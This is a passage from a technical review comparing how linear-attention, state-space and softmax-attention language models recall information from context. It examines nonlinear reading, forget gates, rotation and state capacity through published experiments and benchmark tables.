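The state holds about as many numbers as a cache for 1,058 tokens, so it saves memory only beyond that length. It is also more than 30 times as large as the state that the same heads would need without squaring, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit came from a sharper match or from the additional room. Mongaras and Larson propose the missing control, which is to enlarge the queries and keys of an ordinary linear layer until its state is the same size. The comparison with softmax is also uneven, because 2Mamba has a short convolution and a forget gate that the softmax model lacked.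 When they replaced the square in 2Mamba with an exponential and kept the other parts, the loss fell slightly below that of ordinary softmax attention.

### A softmax over 64 slots

Gated Slot Attention keeps the memory small and puts the nonlinear step in the reading. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling*, gave each head 64 slots, each with its own key κⱼ and value νⱼ. Every new token changes every slot by an amount that depends on that slot's gate αⱼ:

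κⱼ → αⱼκⱼ + (1 − αⱼ)kₜ,  νⱼ → αⱼνⱼ + (1 − αⱼ)vₜ.

The layer then applies ordinary softmax attention to the 64 slots as if they were tokens. A query can concentrate on one slot, but each slot contains a weighted average of many tokens, which the query cannot separate.

Removing the softmax from a 340-million-parameter model raised its perplexity from 13.51 to 14.03, an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats per token. Replacing the softmax with ReLU gave 13.69, so much of the benefit came from having some nonlinear step, and less from the exponential itself. Increasing the number of memory slots from 32 to 128 lowered perplexity from 13.74 to 13.46. Removing the gates had a far larger effect than any of these changes, raising perplexity to 16.94.

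The recall results favor the softmax reading more strongly. Zhang and colleagues tested models on six tasks that require finding an answer in a text of up to 2,000 tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated Slot Attention averaged 31.8%, compared with 25.9% for HGRN2, a gated linear attention model with a state of the same size, and 36.9% for a transformer. But HGRN2 may be a weak baseline, because Mamba scored 27.7% with half the state. Gated linear attention with twice the state scored 31.4%, so in this comparison a sharper reading helped recall about as much as doubling the memory.

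### Switching between several linear memories

*Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) makes the reading nonlinear in a different way. Its example is an essay that compares Harry Styles with Harry Potter. What a model should retrieve for "Harry" depends on which of them the current paragraph discusses, but a single matrix returns the same linear function of the query in both cases.

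The switching layer divides its fixed state into several matrices. For each entry of the output, it computes one linear reading per matrix and mixes the readings with weights that depend on the current input. When it writes, it uses the delta rule and most strongly updates the matrices that the input favors and that already predict the new value well. The function from query to output is then roughly piecewise linear, so it can approximate softmax more closely. In an artificial task of imitating one softmax head, the layer did better than DeltaNet at every state size tested.

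They also trained language models with 374 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, with the same state size for all the recurrent models, and tested them on the same six recall tasks. The table combines their results with those for Gated Slot Attention. The last column shows the share of the gap between the linear model and the transformer that the nonlinear model closed.

| Model size | Linear reading | Nonlinear reading, same state size | Transformer | Share of gap closed |
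|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | HGRN2: 25.9 | Gated Slot Attention: 31.8 | 36.9 | 54% |
| 2.7 billion | HGRN2: 29.5 | Gated Slot Attention: 36.5 | 41.7 | 57% |
| 374 million | DeltaNet: 17.3 | Switching: 19.7 | 28.3 | 22% |
| 374 million | Gated DeltaNet: 19.2 | Switching with a forget gate: 20.5 | 28.3 | 14% |

In each comparison, the nonlinear model recalled better at the same state size, but a large gap remained. The shares are rough because the models in each row differ in more than how they read, and the switching layer also writes nonlinearly. With a forget gate, the switching layer's lead over Gated DeltaNet was only 1.3 points. Its best version, which also keeps its choice of matrix steady from one token to the next, reached 20.6%, compared with 20.3% for Kimi Delta Attention, which reads linearly.

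Results on an artificial task suggest that memory size and nonlinearity can partly substitute for each other. In this version of associative recall, each of 32 keys has four values, and an earlier context token determines which value is correct. A switching model with a state of 4,096 numbers was almost perfect. The other recurrent models also solved the task or came close, but they needed larger states.

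### Looking up a cell in a large table

*Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) combines a memory of fixed size with very sharp reading. It projects each key to 12 numbers per head and keeps only their signs. The 12 signs select one of 2¹² = 4,096 cells in a table, and the layer adds the token's value to that cell. A query with the same 12 signs reads the average of the values in the cell. The number of key dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, as in the width bounds for addressing.

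Signs have no useful gradient, so during training the layer uses a smooth match:

match(q, k) = Πᵢ (1 + tanh(qᵢ)tanh(kᵢ)) / 2.

Each factor is close to 1 if the two numbers are large in magnitude and have the same sign, and close to 0 if they are large in magnitude and have opposite signs. A disagreement in just one of the 12 positions can therefore bring the whole product close to 0. The match is also separable, because multiplying out the product gives 4,096 terms, each a function of q times a function of k. So a separable match can be sharp, but each extra sign doubles the size of the table.

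The test was a variant of associative recall in which each input position contained both halves of a pair, so one layer was enough. The input consisted of the pairs, then 64 distractors, then eight questions.

| Layer | Numbers stored at 512 pairs | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs | 512 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 1.07 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct access attention | 2.97 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
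| Linear attention | 8,448 | 100% | 99.3% | 65.2% | 34.0% |
| Mamba-style state-space model | 8,448 | chance | chance | chance | chance |

Direct access attention recalled everything with a memory of fixed size, and at 512 pairs it used less than a thousandth as many operations per token as softmax attention. But its table holds about 350 times as many numbers as the linear attention state, and nearly three times as many as the softmax cache at the longest length tested. The comparison with linear attention is therefore weak evidence about whether sharp selection or memory size made the difference.

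Smaller tables also worked at 128 pairs, where models with only 6 signs per head, and hence 64 cells, answered every question correctly. Their tables held about 46,000 numbers, roughly a seventh of the softmax cache at that length. Linear attention was also almost perfect at 128 pairs, so this result does not separate the explanations. That would require testing small tables with 256 or 512 pairs, and Dennis and colleagues do not report such a test. Each result comes from a single training run on random symbols.

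The state-space model failed even though its state is exactly as large as linear attention's. It solved the task with 32 pairs but was at chance with 64. Tripling its state raised accuracy at 64 pairs to 61%, but it was still at chance with 128. So when layers have equal memory, how they write to it and read from it can determine whether they recall anything.

### Sharp reading of a very crude memory

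Sharp reading cannot recover what a memory has lost. Singh (2026), in *EMA Is Not All You Need*, tried to demonstrate this with exponential moving averages, or traces. Each trace is a single vector that the model updates as

hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + αxₜ.

Each layer has three traces, with α equal to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. They have no keys, no matrix and no gate, so a token's content doesn't affect how fast it fades. Even in the slowest trace, a token's contribution falls to 36% after 50 steps and to about 2% after 200. These traces are much cruder than linear attention, let alone Gated DeltaNet. A 130-million-parameter model with only these traces as context reached a perplexity of 260 on web text. GPT-2 small, a transformer of similar size, reached 33 after training on about five times as much data.

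Singh then trained three small models that differed in how they used the traces. The loss was 7.61 nats with a fixed linear readout, 7.57 with linear attention and 7.60 with softmax attention. Singh concludes that the traces are the bottleneck, citing the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that says no computation can add information its input lacks.

The theorem is sound, but the experiment is weak support for applying it here. The models had two layers and trained for only 500 steps. A loss of 7.6 nats is a perplexity of about 2,000, while Singh's own baseline, which uses only token frequencies, has a perplexity of 963 on web text. The two figures come from different collections of text, but models this far behind have probably not learned to use context at all, in which case nearly equal losses are unsurprising. Also, the linear attention version takes its values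 directly from the input tokens rather than from the traces, so the traces did not limit all three models in the same way.

### More states, read linearly

*Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite case, a memory that grows without sharp selection. The layer divides the earlier text into stretches, short for recent text and longer for older text, and keeps a separate linear-attention matrix for each. After 15 tokens, for example, one matrix covers the first eight tokens, one the next four, one the next two, and one the latest token. The layer merges stretches as the text continues, so the number of matrices grows with the logarithm of the text's length and is at most 15 for a text of 16,384 tokens.

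The output is a weighted sum of one linear reading per matrix:

oₜ = λ₁S₁ᵀqₜ + λ₂S₂ᵀqₜ + …

The layer computes the weights λ from the current token. As in the earlier separability argument, if all the weights are equal, the sum is the same as that of plain linear attention, as Guo and colleagues point out. The additional matrices help only because the layer can emphasize one stretch of text over another, and it does so without comparing the query with the contents of either.

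The method produced mostly small gains on MQAR when applied to Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. With vectors of dimension 32, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.5% for Mamba-2 and from 79.0% to 84.4% for Gated DeltaNet. A transformer exceeded 99% even with dimension 16.

The language models had 700 to 800 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Guo and colleagues tested them on six tasks that require retrieving one or more items from a long text. The percentages below are averages of the six scores they publish at each length.

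| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 41.8 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Mamba-2, log-linear | 53.6 | 45.9 | 20.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 53.8 | 35.7 | 21.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet, log-linear | 60.0 | 41.2 | 25.2 |
| Transformer of similar size | 73.7 | 69.4 | 61.3 |

Adding memory that is read linearly clearly helps, especially for Mamba-2, but at 16,000 tokens both log-linear models remain far behind the transformer. Each model was trained only once, so small differences are uncertain.

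This only partly tests a growing memory, because the memory grows so slowly. Near the end of a 16,384-token text, the first 8,192 tokens all share one matrix, and the forget gates of the original models still weaken old material within it. *Dynamic Linear Attention* (2026) makes the related criticism that a fixed schedule can merge important tokens into a coarse summary too early.

*Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (Islam and Cong, 2026) adds a second set of matrices with the opposite arrangement, using short stretches for the first tokens of the text and long stretches for later ones. Average accuracy on MQAR over ten training runs rose from 76.4% to 96.1%. On six retrieval tasks with 6,144 tokens of text, the average for language models of about equal size rose from 27.0% to 50.0%.

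Each matrix is still read linearly, so memory and its arrangement account for a good part of the deficit in log-linear models. It is harder to say which change mattered, because the new matrices roughly double the memory, give finer access to early text, and have no forget gate. A separate gate controls how strongly each token enters them, and nothing weakens that token's contribution afterward.

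### Sharp reading of half the tokens

Even if sharp selection needs a growing memory, that memory may not need to store every token. *Context by Distinct Information* (Pal and Rojkova, 2026) tested a form of softmax attention that stores a token only if its key differs enough from all the keys already in the cache. The cache therefore grows with the number of distinct keys instead of the length of the text.

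Small four-layer models were trained to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, with sequences of 512 characters. Over three training runs, full attention averaged 2.029 bits per character. The selective version averaged 2.014 while storing 49% of the tokens, and a simple state-space model averaged 2.191. The two attention models differ by well under the variation between runs, so discarding about half the tokens did not measurably worsen predictions.

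However, this text requires little recall. In a shorter training run, a sliding window covering 12% of the tokens reached 2.262 bits, better than the 2.305 bits reached by a selective cache that kept 20%. If recent characters are enough, the experiment is weak evidence about which older ones a model needs.

Distant information was more useful in a test on insurance records, where models predicted the next diagnosis code in a patient's history of up to 1,024 events. Full attention averaged 8.40 bits per event, and the selective cache averaged 8.48 while keeping 53% of the events, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. A sliding window over 256 events did worse, at 8.63. When Pal and Rojkova added a state-space path beside the attention, the loss fell to 8.11 with full attention and 8.09 with a selective cache that kept 45% of the events. In this test too, sharp attention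 worked about as well without a complete record.

These savings come from repetition: diagnosis codes recur, and characters recur constantly, so many keys are nearly the same. In the Phonebook task or MQAR, every name or key is new, and a cache that discarded one would lose the answer stored with it. The counting argument still applies to such text, so the memory has to grow with the number of separate facts, however sharply the model reads it.

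## Adding and removing forgetting

A fixed-size memory can't keep every fact, but it can discard some to protect the rest. Most recurrent language models do this with a forget gate. This forgetting could be why they recall badly, but it could also be an advantage over softmax attention, which has no built-in way to discard old text. Researchers have tested both ideas by adding a forget gate to softmax attention and by comparing fixed-state models with different gates.

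### What a gate erases and what it clears

A constant gate of 0.99 leaves 0.7% of a memory after 500 tokens, and a gate of 0.999 leaves 61%. But the gate also weakens the other memories that interfere with it. Suppose plain linear attention has stored 10,000 associations with random keys. When it reads one of them, the others add noise that grows with the square root of their number. With a gate of 0.999, most of the others are so faint that together they add only as much noise as 1/(1 − 0.999²), or about 500, associations at full strength. This reduces the noise by a factor of √(10,000/500), or about 4.5.

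An association itself fades by that factor in about 1,500 tokens. The gate therefore makes associations from the last 1,500 tokens easier to read and older ones harder to read. With a gate of 0.99, the dividing point is about 260 tokens.

A gate that the model computes from the input can sometimes avoid this trade-off. If the 10,000 tokens are ten unrelated documents of equal length, the gate can stay at 1 within each document and drop to 0 at each boundary. This removes interference from earlier documents without weakening anything from the current one. This doesn't work for a phone book followed by a question, because no entry is safe to erase until the question arrives. So forgetting should help most when the text shows what has become irrelevant or when the model mainly needs recent material, and it should hurt when any old detail might still matter.

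### A forget gate on attention scores

Lin and colleagues built the Forgetting Transformer to test a forget gate without a fixed state. Each attention head computes a gate from the current input,

fₜ = σ(w·xₜ + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As in a recurrent model, the head multiplies an earlier token's weight by every gate since that token. Before the usual division that makes the weights add up to 1, the weight of token i is

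exp(qₜ·kᵢ) × fᵢ₊₁ × … × fₜ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ + Dₜᵢ),  with  Dₜᵢ = log fᵢ₊₁ + … + log fₜ.

The gate therefore becomes a penalty on the attention score, like ALiBi's but dependent on the input.

This kind of forgetting does less damage than decay in a recurrent state. Suppose, for example, that the correct token is 500 tokens back and has a score of 10, while a wrong token next to the query has a score of 8. A constant gate of 0.99 lowers the correct token's score by about 5, which leaves it with only 5% of the weight. But if training makes the query vector five times as long, the scores become 50 and 40, and because the penalty is still about 5, the correct token gets 99% of the weight.

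In normalized linear attention, the same gate multiplies the correct token's score by 0.007, which leaves that token with about 0.8% of the weight, whatever the length of the query. Softmax attention can overcome the decay with a strong match, and the key and value remain intact in the cache.

### Softmax attention with and without the gate

Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on about 48 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384 tokens. They compared the Forgetting Transformer with an ordinary transformer, Mamba-2, HGRN2 and DeltaNet, and tested both transformers with a standard block and an improved block. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model. The Forgetting Transformer used no position encoding, since its gates already depend on distance.

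In both block designs, it had lower loss than the ordinary transformer, and its loss kept falling throughout the 16,384 tokens. The recurrent models' loss began to flatten around 5,000 tokens and stopped improving after about 10,000.

The researchers also hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco inside long, irrelevant text and asked about it at the end. The Forgetting Transformer answered almost perfectly at every length up to 16,384 tokens. The ordinary transformers were perfect when the hidden sentence came with its question, but sometimes failed when it didn't. All three recurrent models did poorly even within their training length.

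The table shows average scores on short tasks and on 14 long-context tasks. The long-context averages combine different metrics, so they are only a rough summary.

| Model | Forget gate | Memory | Short tasks | Long-context tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard block | no | grows | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| Forgetting Transformer, standard block | yes | grows | 49.8 | 18.3 |
| Transformer, improved block | no | grows | 50.4 | 21.2 |
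| Forgetting Transformer, improved block | yes | grows | 50.9 | 21.4 |
| Mamba-2 | yes | fixed | 50.2 | 13.7 |
| HGRN2 | yes | fixed | 49.5 | 11.7 |
| DeltaNet | no | fixed | 48.0 | 12.6 |

The comparison separates the effects of decay from those of compression. A forget gate isn't enough to cause the recall deficit, because the Forgetting Transformer has a gate but not the deficit. Leaving out the gate isn't enough to cure the deficit either, because DeltaNet has no gate and still failed the retrieval test. DeltaNet does overwrite old associations, though, so it still forgets.

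The experiment doesn't show that strong decay is harmless, because the model learns its gates and can keep them open where needed. Lin and colleagues found one head in which almost everything but nearby text had faded, and another that still attended across the whole context. A recurrent model can also keep some gates open, but those heads collect interference from thousands of tokens in one state. A recurrent model may have to forget because it compresses, which would fit the finding that removing decay from Mamba barely changed how well it transferred to unfamiliar text.

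### How much the gate helps, and when

In smaller models with 360 million parameters, Lin and colleagues compared a gate that depends on the input with gates that use either a learned or a fixed constant for each head. The input-dependent gate had the lowest loss in both block designs, for every range of constant rates they tried.

The constant gates also needed careful starting values. They did extremely badly when started at 0.5, which erases 99.9% of a memory in ten tokens, but the input-dependent gates trained well from about the same starting point.

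Part of the gate's benefit comes from the information it gives about position. In the standard block, a model with neither a gate nor rotary encoding had a perplexity of 29.30. Rotary encoding alone lowered it to 7.49, the gate alone to 7.25, and both together to 7.19. Adding the gate to a model that already had rotary encoding saved about 0.04 nats per token, which is a fairer estimate of what forgetting itself contributes than the drop from 29.30 to 7.25.

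This benefit grew with the length of the training sequences and shrank as models got larger and trained on more text. When trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, the standard-block version had no clear advantage except on texts longer than those in training. Larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text without a gate, so the gate might matter less in today's largest models, but Lin and colleagues didn't test any model above 760 million parameters.

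A newer comparison, *Forget Attention* (Shin, 2026), found even smaller gains. Shin trained models with 50 to 369 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, with three runs of each main model. Adding the gate to a transformer with rotary encoding lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.014 nats, but had no consistent effect on finding a five-digit passkey. Accuracy went from 14% to 10% in the smallest models, 63% to 70% in the middle size, and 81% to 73% in the largest.

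Forgetting thus gives a small benefit that ordinary softmax attention lacks, at least at these sizes. But when Lin and colleagues discarded text purely by age, restricting a transformer to a window of 2,048 tokens, the model's loss stopped improving early and it did poorly on the hidden-sentence test.

### Forget gates within fixed-state models

In fixed-state models, a gate can matter much more. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* with SelectivBench, a set of artificial tasks for models with roughly 10 to 100 million parameters. An artificial grammar generates a sequence of hidden states, but the model sees only symbols that can each stand for 40 different states. It must infer the correct state from the earlier symbols.

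Two harder versions add distractors. One puts up to ten noise tokens between symbols. These tokens are easy to recognize because they look different from real symbols. The other version inserts ordinary symbols where the grammar doesn't allow them, so the model needs the context to recognize them as distractors. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models.

| Model | Forget gate | Numbers in state, per layer | No distractors | Noise tokens | Misplaced symbols |
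|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | no | 105,000 | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Gated linear attention | yes | 52,000 | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Mamba | yes | 166,000 | 89% | 71% | 63% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 210,000 | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 332,000 | 92% | 67% | 64% |
| Transformer | no | grows | 86% | 77% | 67% |

The closest comparison is between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which adds a gate and did 22 to 37 points better. Gated DeltaNet also had twice the state, but that is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because gated linear attention had half of DeltaNet's state and still did much better than DeltaNet.

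Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's weakness to its inability to forget quickly. Each head in these models has 81 dimensions, so the delta rule would need at least 81 updates to clear a head's state, whereas a forget gate can clear it in one. They argue that noise tokens therefore overload DeltaNet's state.

Their own numbers don't fit this last step very well. DeltaNet got only half the answers right without distractors, and noise lowered its score by 9 points, compared with 18 for Mamba and 25 for Mamba-2. The Mamba models in the noise task were somewhat smaller, which may explain part of their drop. DeltaNet can also avoid writing a noise token by setting its write strength βₜ close to zero. The results suggest that fast forgetting helps a small state follow a changing sequence, but not that its main use is to clear away noise.

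Mamba and Mamba-2 did best among the recurrent models on misplaced symbols. Bouhadjar and colleagues point to the models' coupled gates: the more the model forgets, the more strongly it writes the new input. Gated linear attention computes forgetting separately from what it writes. But the two Mamba models also had at least three times as much state as gated linear attention, so coupled gates are only one possible reason for their lead.

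The transformer's full cache didn't help it with much longer gaps. The researchers trained the models with gaps of up to ten noise tokens and tested them with gaps of up to 100. The transformer's accuracy fell fastest, almost to chance, while Gated DeltaNet's fell less. The transformer still had every symbol in its cache, so it must have failed to select the right ones at unfamiliar distances.

### Rotation as well as decay

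A forget gate marks a memory as old only by making it weaker. Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, argue that good recall also needs rotation, which changes a memory's direction and leaves its strength alone. They start from an exact identity for the exponential in softmax attention:

exp(q·k) = exp((|q|² + |k|²)/2) × E[cos(ω·(q − k))],

where E is the average over random vectors ω from a standard normal distribution. For each ω, one can compute the corresponding part of attention as a linear recurrence whose state rotates as the query changes. Softmax attention is then an average over infinitely many rotating recurrences, while ordinary gated linear attention has only decay.

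Their argument for decay comes from signal processing. A state that only rotates works like a Fourier transform of the text so far, and the abrupt edge of that text spreads each frequency into its neighbors. Engineers avoid this by fading the signal toward the edge. A forget gate similarly fades old tokens.

This is a reason to try the combination, but it doesn't prove that recall needs it. Movahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the rotations inside softmax attention cancel except for the difference between the current query and the key. The rotations carry no information about position and are another way to write the content match. Ordinary softmax attention also recalls well without a forget gate, so if decay is necessary, it is only necessary for fixed states.

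Selective RoPE computes a rotation angle from each token and rotates the queries and keys by the running sum of these angles. The state stays the same size. The experiments mainly add it to gated linear attention, and it gave the largest improvement on MQAR of the methods compared. On a separate set of artificial tasks, the average rose from 65.9% without rotation to 73.2% with the best version of Selective RoPE. Ordinary rotary encoding, which uses fixed angles, already reached 72.5%, so most of the gain came from adding any rotation.

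On real text the results were mixed. With 1.3 billion parameters, Selective RoPE lowered gated linear attention's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.18 to 17.87, but also lowered its average on common-sense tasks from 55.2% to 54.6%. With 370 million parameters, perplexity rose slightly and the task average improved slightly. Every version kept its forget gate, so these experiments test whether rotation helps when added to decay, but not whether decay is necessary.

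Shin's models include rotation and decay in attention scores and in a fixed state. Shin's own design adds two terms to the usual softmax score: the penalty from the Forgetting Transformer and a second content match that rotates and decays with distance. At 369 million parameters, this model retrieved 93% of passkeys at 2,048 tokens. Mamba-3, which applies rotation and decay to a fixed state, retrieved 23% in its single run, though its average loss was slightly lower. Removing rotation from the smallest version of Shin's design reduced passkey accuracy from 63% to 45%. Rotation can apparently help retrieval, but rotation and decay together didn't make a fixed state retrieve as well as attention.

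### Reading less of a memory without erasing it

Log-linear attention can use decay in another way because it keeps a separate matrix for each stretch of text. A low weight λ on one matrix reduces that stretch's influence on the current token without erasing it, so a later token can still use it. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (Amin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "decay" to refer to these weights.

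Amin and colleagues found that the weights in a trained model with the original layer were nearly constant, between 0.688 and 0.698. They added a small two-layer network that lets the weights vary more with the input. On MQAR with 4 to 16 pairs, average accuracy over several training runs rose from about 35% with the original layer to about 67% with the new weights. The best run of each reached 99%, so the original could solve the task but more often failed to learn it. The improvement therefore comes mainly from more reliable training rather than greater memory capacity.

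The results for 32 pairs are harder to interpret. For the original layer, the paper lists an average of 2.9% over five runs and a best run of 99.3%. These can't both be right, since that run alone would bring the average to about 20%. A separate set of runs gave 61% for the original and 99.6% for the new version. The gains in language modeling were small. In the smaller of two models, which had three runs, perplexity fell from 257.0 to 256.8.

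### Keeping what a cue names

If the input indicates in advance which information will be needed, a model can safely forget the rest. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, tested whether recurrent models do this. They trained small models from scratch on lists of random key-value pairs, with a cue before each list that could name keys from later questions. With 1,024 pairs, a four-layer RWKV-7 model recalled 95% of the cued values and 7.5% of the others.

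The cue mattered only when the state was too small for the whole list, and the model learned to save space only in that case. With 128 pairs, the cue raised accuracy by 77 points in the smallest model and by almost nothing in the largest, whose state had room for most of the pairs.

Different parts of the state also had different roles. Park and Yang processed the same list with and without a cue, then copied half of the state from the cued run into the uncued run. Copying the slowly decaying half transferred most of the cue's benefit, while copying the fast-decaying half did not. One part of a state can therefore decay quickly while another retains information for a long time, so a model's average decay rate is a poor guide to what it can recall.

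Models trained on ordinary language rarely used such cues. Park and Yang gave pretrained models a sentence naming the person they would be asked about, followed by a list of short fictional biographies. Only RWKV-7 models reliably benefited from that sentence, mostly by matching the exact name. When the largest, with 13.3 billion parameters, was told to remember a person, its recall rose by 46 points, but when it was told to ignore the same person, its recall still rose by 35 points. These models can protect some information from being overwritten, but they don't reliably choose it based on what the text says will matter.

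A limited memory can even help when a task depends more on a general pattern than on exact details. Park and Yang gave models some of the pixels of a handwritten digit, in random order, and trained them only to repeat the values of those pixels. A transformer repeated them perfectly but did no better than chance on pixels it hadn't been given. RWKV-7 repeated 97% of the given pixels correctly and also got 86% of the hidden ones right, with ink and background weighted equally. It had apparently compressed the given pixels into a rough representation of the whole digit.

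They then added a recency penalty to the transformer's attention scores, with a half-life of 512 tokens (equivalent to a constant gate of about 0.9986). In a single run, the model's accuracy on hidden pixels rose from 50% to 83%, but its recall of the given pixels fell from 100% to 83%. The completed digits were blurry and resembled the average of many digits. Unlike the learned gate in the Forgetting Transformer, this penalty damaged recall, even though the model still had every pixel in its cache.

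## Changing the training or the prompt but not the architecture

Training cannot enlarge a recurrent state. If a fixed-state model recalls much more after a change in its training, the state must already have had room for the information, and something other than memory size was limiting recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto based a series of experiments on this reasoning. They measured how much language models recall after ordinary training, then how much a single layer can hold when trained only on recall. Finally, they changed the language-model training to bring the models' recall closer to the layer's capacity.

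### Exact cues at a long distance

Their five language models have about 340 million parameters each. They were trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. One uses softmax attention, and the other four use gated linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), respectively.

The fixed-state models trail softmax attention mainly on AR hits, the rare word pairs that repeat within a text, where their loss is 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher. Because AR hits make up only 1.7% of the tokens, this deficit adds 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the average loss. KDA more than makes up for it by predicting other tokens slightly better than softmax attention. Training minimizes the average loss, so it puts very little pressure on a model to improve its recall.

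The deficit is much larger at longer distances. The fixed-state models trail by 0.07 to 0.15 nats on AR hits when the earlier occurrence is fewer than 512 tokens back, and by 0.33 to 0.56 nats when it is further back.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also checked whether the same token came just before the first and second mentions of a rare token in a text. If "Professor Okafor" appears twice, the second "Professor" is an exact cue for the name, but that cue is missing if the second mention is "a letter to Okafor".

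| Second mention of a rare token | Softmax loss | Fixed-state models, difference from softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Same preceding token, 1–511 tokens back | 1.79 | +0.13 to +0.24 |
| Same preceding token, 512 or more back | 2.41 | +0.52 to +0.85 |
| New preceding token, 1–511 tokens back | 4.03 | −0.11 to +0.14 |
| New preceding token, 512 or more back | 5.36 | +0.02 to +0.20 |

Softmax attention has its clearest advantage when an exact cue points to something far back in the context. Without the cue, it also predicts a repeated name badly, probably because little in the preceding word suggests that the name is about to return.

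### Prompts that use the document's own words

The usual recall benchmarks often hide this advantage, because their questions don't repeat the document's wording. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore replaced each question with the four words just before the answer in the document. For example, they replaced a question about who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth* with "Goblin King (played by", which the model should continue with "David Bowie".

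The table shows the percentage of correct answers under ordinary training. SWDE and FDA test fact extraction from documents, and the other four tasks are question answering.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Softmax, original prompt | KDA, original prompt | Softmax, four-word prefix | KDA, four-word prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DROP | 309 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
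| TriviaQA | 346 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 84.0 | 70.3 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 65.8 | 36.7 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 18.8 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 50.5 | 12.6 | 69.5 | 14.3 |

With the original prompts, KDA matches or beats softmax attention on the three tasks with short texts. With the prefix, softmax attention leads on all six tasks, by 10 to 14 points on the short texts and 29 to 55 points on the long ones. Text length seems to matter at least as much as the wording of the prompt, which Lindqvist and Orvieto emphasize.

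A model might also know the answer from its training. To check, the researchers replaced the answer throughout the document with random words of similar length, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie". On a subset of TriviaQA, the softmax model reproduced the substitute in 16% of cases with the original prompt and 74% with the prefix. KDA did so in 14% and 60%. When they removed the document and left only the four words, neither model exceeded about 7% on any task. The higher scores with the prefix therefore come from the document.

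The original prompts are a weaker test of recall. After the substitution, both models still gave the real TriviaQA answer about 14% of the time, although it was no longer in the text.

### How many pairs one layer can hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity by training single layers on MQAR, the task with many random key-value pairs followed by many queries. With a state of 1,024 numbers, the best layers recalled close to 32 pairs. Making the state four times smaller or larger changed the number of pairs by about the same factor. Capacity was roughly one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. Koren and colleagues' theory for Mamba predicts a similar dependence on state size and vocabulary.

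The rest of the layer mattered much less. At a fixed state size, most versions stayed close to the rule as the number of parameters varied from 0.27 to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16. The update rules also approached similar capacities, although layers with forget gates learned more slowly. When a sequence contained more pairs than the rule allows, accuracy fell gradually, as expected if interference between the stored pairs was growing.

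Each layer of the 340-million-parameter language models has a state of 131,072 numbers, so the rule predicts that a layer can recall about 3,600 pairs. To test this, the researchers trained single layers of that size on sequences of about 16,000 tokens and gradually added pairs. With 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

This is strong evidence against the idea that these language models forget because their states are full, since a text of 4,096 tokens can contain at most 2,048 separate pairs and the models have 20 layers. But the single layer in this test had only the pairs to store, while a language model also needs its state for purposes other than exact recall. The test also used random keys, while names and phrases in real text resemble one another, which should increase interference.

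### Gates that did not stay open

Copying random tokens gave almost the same capacity, about one token for every 30 numbers in the state. At each step of the copy, the layer received the correct preceding token (teacher forcing), so one mistake didn't carry over to later steps. The state was also frozen during the repetition so nothing could overwrite it.

The table shows how well layers with 131,072 numbers in their state copied 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

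| Layer | Forget gate | Accuracy | Tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 91.4% | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | none | 90.4% | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one rate per head | 88.0% | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention | one rate per head | 83.7% | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention | one rate per channel | 66.8% | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one rate per channel | 48.5% | 1,988 |

The layers with one decay rate per head had learned to forget almost nothing, and removing their decay entirely did not change their accuracy. In the layers with a separate rate for each channel, most channels kept nearly everything for the whole 4,096 tokens, while the rest lost more than half of their content at every step. These fast-forgetting channels made up 31% of the total in gated linear attention and 44% in KDA.

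Unusable channels account for most of the lost accuracy. Gated linear attention kept 69% of its channels usable and reached 73% of plain linear attention's accuracy, while KDA kept 56% usable and reached 54% of DeltaNet's. Both layers had enough memory, but training had left part of it useless for this task.

Removing the decay after training lowered accuracy to 58.4% in gated linear attention and to 0.4% in KDA, presumably because the rest of each layer had adapted to the fast-forgetting channels. These results come from one training run per layer. KDA was the best fixed-state model on ordinary text, so a gate that is useful for language can reduce accuracy on a pure storage task.

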